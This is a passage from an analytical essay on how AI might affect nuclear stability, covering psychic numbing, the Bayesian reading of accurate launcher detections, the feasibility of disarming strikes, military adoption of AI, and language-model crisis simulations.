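The psychologist Paul Slovic and the security scholar Herbert Lin are more pessimistic, because they think accurate information can also lead to disaster. In *AI doesn’t need ‘superintelligence’ or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that AI could do so by giving leaders too much information, too fast for the human mind to weigh, even if it never launches a weapon or recommends a strike.

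Their evidence is the survey of Americans about a war with Iran described earlier. Everyone had exact casualty figures throughout, yet a strike that would kill 2 million civilians had nearly as much support as one that would kill 100,000, an effect called psychic numbing. Support for the larger strike fell to 5.1 per cent when people who had first considered it could compare the two, though more of them then chose some nuclear option.

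The survey is good evidence that correct numbers do not guarantee a sound decision. It did not involve AI, though, so the claim that AI will make numbing worse is an inference. The collapse in support for the larger strike suggests that how options are arranged can make people more sensitive to deaths. Software that always showed the expected deaths from a nuclear strike next to those from every non-nuclear option might help, depending on who designed it.

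Slovic and Lin also imagine a military exercise in which AI correctly detects mobile missile launchers on the move, and a worried official suspects that the other side is preparing for something. A correct detection can support very different conclusions, depending on what the official believes about the other side. Before the report arrives, Astria's official puts the chance that Belmar is planning an attack at 2 per cent. Belmar would move its launchers out of their bases in 90 per cent of cases if it was planning an attack, and in 60 per cent if it was only afraid of being attacked. The official should therefore raise the estimate to about 3 per cent after reading the report. An official who wrongly believed that a frightened Belmar would move its launchers only 6 per cent of the time would raise it to about 23 per cent. Better sensors cannot correct that mistaken belief about how Belmar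 behaves when it is afraid.

### The fear of a disarming strike

States put nuclear weapons on submarines and mobile launchers, which are hard to find, so that they can retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. As long as both sides have this second-strike capability, neither gains by attacking first. AI might make the submarines and launchers easier to find.

The worry predates today's AI models. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reported that experts convened by RAND believed smarter analysis, combined with more sensors, could convince countries that their nuclear forces were increasingly vulnerable. An article carried by the World Economic Forum (2018) described a system that would combine drone feeds, satellite data and even social media posts into a complete picture of an adversary's weapons. A state that expected to lose its ability to strike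 back would look for ways to restore it, even if they were dangerous.

Finding the weapons is only part of the attacker's problem. Horowitz notes that an attacker would have to track launchers across a large country all at once, send their positions to its forces, and hit them before they moved. A launcher that drives at 40 kilometres an hour can travel 10 kilometres in the 15 minutes a missile might take to arrive. By then it could be anywhere in an area of up to 314 square kilometres, so the missile would probably miss unless it could receive new directions in flight.

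The attacker also needs a near-perfect success rate, because a single surviving launcher could destroy one of the attacker's cities. If Belmar has 20 launchers and Astria has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, Astria has only a 36 per cent chance of destroying them all. At 99 per cent each, the chance is still only 82 per cent.

Sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could detect submarines on their way to the open ocean. Horowitz doubts that this would make submarines detectable throughout the oceans. Small underwater drones have little power, communicating under water is difficult, and monitoring even a known passage would take a great many sensors. These physical limits are better established than most claims about AI and war, though progress in batteries and electronics could reduce them.

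Astria would be reckless to attack with a 36 per cent chance of complete success, but that may not reassure Belmar. Belmar may not know what Astria's chance is, and Astria has no way to prove that its secret tracking system is bad. In a crisis, Belmar might feel that it had to use its weapons or lose them. It could prepare for that danger safely, by building more launchers or hiding them better, or dangerously, by planning to launch on warning. Belmar might even go to war a few years early because, like a declining state facing a rising one, it fears being weaker later.

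Horowitz therefore expects a country's confidence in its second strike to determine how much risk it takes with AI. The United States is secure enough to keep people closely involved, while North Korea, or even Pakistan, might be more tempted to automate. Russia's Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-armed torpedo whose status is disputed, may reflect a similar concern about its second strike. An uncrewed submarine that could stay at sea for years might make a small nuclear power's second strike more secure and so give it a reason to stay calm in a crisis, but nobody would be on board to notice an error.

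Conventional weapons can create the same fear by accident. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns that AI-assisted strikes on infrastructure connected with nuclear weapons could prompt nuclear retaliation. According to the paper, India launched such an attack during its 2025 war with Pakistan. Pakistan did not retaliate with nuclear weapons, which shows that retaliation is not automatic, but one case is little evidence of what would happen in a longer war or with a more frightened government.

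### How far armed forces have gone

These dangers depend on what armed forces deploy. In 2024, Scharre and Depp argued that AI in nuclear command brought both opportunities and risks. They returned to the subject in June 2026 in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* and judged that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the US Department of Defense. Some nuclear work continued, such as protecting command systems from cyberattack, but the department was concentrating on intelligence analysis, planning, operations and office work.

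That assessment is more solid than a forecast because it rests on current practice. It is reassuring about machines that launch nuclear weapons, but less so about the danger that worries Slovic and Lin, because a false or badly understood report would enter a crisis through intelligence analysis and planning. The report about the Chinese ship came from an ordinary analyst using a chatbot.

Horowitz thinks both optimists and pessimists could be right at different times. Early enthusiasm leads people to trust a new technology more than it deserves. Accidents and disappointments then make them trust it too little, even as it improves, until experience eventually brings their trust into line with its performance. In the American Civil War, leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles although better breech-loading ones were ready, which probably hurt their army. A military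 that distrusted good warning software could likewise disregard it when it correctly identified an alarm as false.

In this account, the danger is greatest when enthusiasm leads armed forces to deploy software that is still unreliable. Horowitz presents the cycle as a conceptual model and acknowledges that some technologies have never followed it. AI may also go through the cycle more than once. If suppliers replace a model every few months, officers could still be learning one version's weaknesses when the next arrives.

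### Looking for ways out

AI might do the most good well before a warning arrives. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, written for the British defence research institute RUSI, Leo Keay proposes using language models to explore how crises could unfold and end. He gives a model a collection of doctrine, history and lessons from wargames, has it weigh escalation against restraint, and runs the same scenario hundreds of times under varying conditions. One scenario is a conflict between the United States and China over Taiwan in 2030.

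In these simulations, the first state to use nuclear weapons usually did so when it was about to lose a regional war, before its survival was at stake. Nuclear use often stayed limited, and decisive victories were rare. Most conflicts ended in stalemate, a pause or bargaining amid severe damage. Keay reached similar conclusions from exercises with people.

The agreement between the two methods is weaker support than it appears. Keay gave the model material that included insights from wargames, so the model may partly have repeated what the wargames had already suggested. Running the model hundreds of times does not fix this, just as weighing something repeatedly does not correct League and Dawson's faulty scale. A leader who read that nuclear use often stays limited might also be more willing to use nuclear weapons.

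However, Keay's main claim doesn't require the model to predict anything. A planner who asks for ways out of a crisis needs one good idea that the staff had missed, and people can judge each idea themselves even if the model can't estimate how likely it is to work. A government can also do this months before a crisis, when there is no time pressure. If Astria's defence staff had asked a model for fifty ways to handle a collision in the strait, waiting a day for better images would very probably have been among them, and the colonel would then have had to argue against it in front of the others.
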